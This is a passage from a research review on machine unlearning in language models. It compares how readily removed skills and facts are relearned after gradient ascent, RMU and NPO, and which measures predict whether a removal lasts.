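Forgetting produced by gradient ascent was especially easy to reverse. When ordinary training resumed, still without the signal for moves in check, the models' preference for legal over unsafe moves rose to 0.81–0.91 within 12 updates. In models that had never been taught the task, it changed by less than 0.03.

The researchers repeated the comparison with two other skills: closing rings correctly in text descriptions of molecules, and making verbs agree with their subjects in English. For molecules, the levels in the table are the probability of the correct symbol. For English, they are the preference for the correct verb form, where 0.5 is chance.

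| Skill | How the model lost it | Level after removal | Level if never taught | Tokens needed if never taught, relative to relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closing rings | Training without the signal | 0.01–0.04 | At most 0.002 | 5.6–7.9 times |
| Closing rings | Gradient ascent | 0.16–0.47 | At most 0.002 | 5.2–10.7 times |
| Closing rings | Version of RMU | 0.09–0.14 | At most 0.002 | 3.7–6.5 times |
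| Verb agreement | Training without the signal or gradient ascent | 0.61–0.74 | 0.50–0.51 | 0.8–2.7 times |

Marosi and Antal conclude that the advantage depends on how far removal lowered the skill. Verb agreement showed the smallest advantage, and removal never lowered it to the level of a never-taught model. This may partly reflect the comparison method, which counts a never-taught model's tokens only from the point where it reaches the other model's starting level. If that level is high, there is less left to learn, so a small ratio does not show that removal was thorough. For molecules, the level after removal did not consistently predict the ratio.

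Even models that had never been taught the skill learned it faster than a new network, because of their other training. The most advanced chess models needed less than 1% of the tokens that a new network needed, or 3.1–7.5% including the preparatory steps. A model therefore needs more training to acquire a skill that was withheld than to recover one that was unlearned, but it can still learn the withheld skill.

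Single facts may leave a smaller advantage in relearning. Zhou (2026), in *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning*, taught a 1.5-billion-parameter model invented facts, then trained it on about 3,000 others until it had partly forgotten the first ones. Relearning a forgotten fact took about 18% fewer updates than learning a new one. Facts whose names and answers had appeared in training, but never together, were also slower to learn than the forgotten ones. The forgetting was accidental and incomplete, so the figure may not apply to deliberate unlearning.

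### Can one predict which removals will last?

The probe results are a first indication that tasks that are easier to forget are not necessarily removed more deeply. The probes detected little removal on any task, so there was little for accuracy, confidence or hidden-state variance to predict.

Results from before retraining can be misleading. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, a method called SCRUB suppressed the forgotten names sooner than gradient ascent or NPO, yet retraining on similar questions could restore them completely. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) found on three models that the methods that scored best before retraining also showed the most recovery after it. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) found that models with almost identical accuracy on the forgotten material differed in how much of it returned after retraining.

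How much forgotten text can be recovered depends on the unlearning method. In *Spectral Unlearning* (2026), NPO left the least recoverable text, and changing how the updates were calculated reduced recovery under every method tested.

Predicting which individual facts will return is harder. J-Access did no better than chance in the test Song and colleagues specified in advance. The best predictor they tried was the probability that the unlearned model still assigned to the answer. Given one fact that returned and one that did not, this measure ranked them correctly only about 58% of the time. Song and colleagues suggest that unlearning disables a pathway shared by many facts, so retraining on a few reopens it for others.

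The stage of training at which a model learns a fact is the most promising link between easy forgetting and lasting removal. Facts learned in fine-tuning are often easier to unlearn, and in Deeb and Roger's test they were usually harder to recover. But that test included only one set of such facts, and the shallow models in the J-Access study recovered most of theirs.

The wording of the forget set may also affect both outcomes. When *Rethinking Benign Relearning* rephrased the questions in varied ways before unlearning, the model forgot faster and recovered less. The developer chooses this wording, so the result does not show that a task with naturally varied questions would stay forgotten. Entanglement looks less useful as a general predictor because Shah and colleagues found that its effect depends on the unlearning method.

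To test this directly, researchers could make the model unlearn each task from the 2024 study, retrain it on a few correct answers, and compare its progress with that of the original Llama 2 given the same answers. This would show whether the first round of fine-tuning had left a lasting advantage, and whether confidence or hidden-state variance predicted the size of that advantage. To test skills from pre-training, they would need to train small models from scratch without each skill, as Marosi and Antal did.

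Forgetting may also depend on differences outside the task, such as the order of a model's training stages. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025) applied unlearning to models that had gone through the same training stages in six different orders. For two of the orders, unlearning also made other wordings of the unwanted answer less likely, while for the other four it made only the targeted wording less likely.
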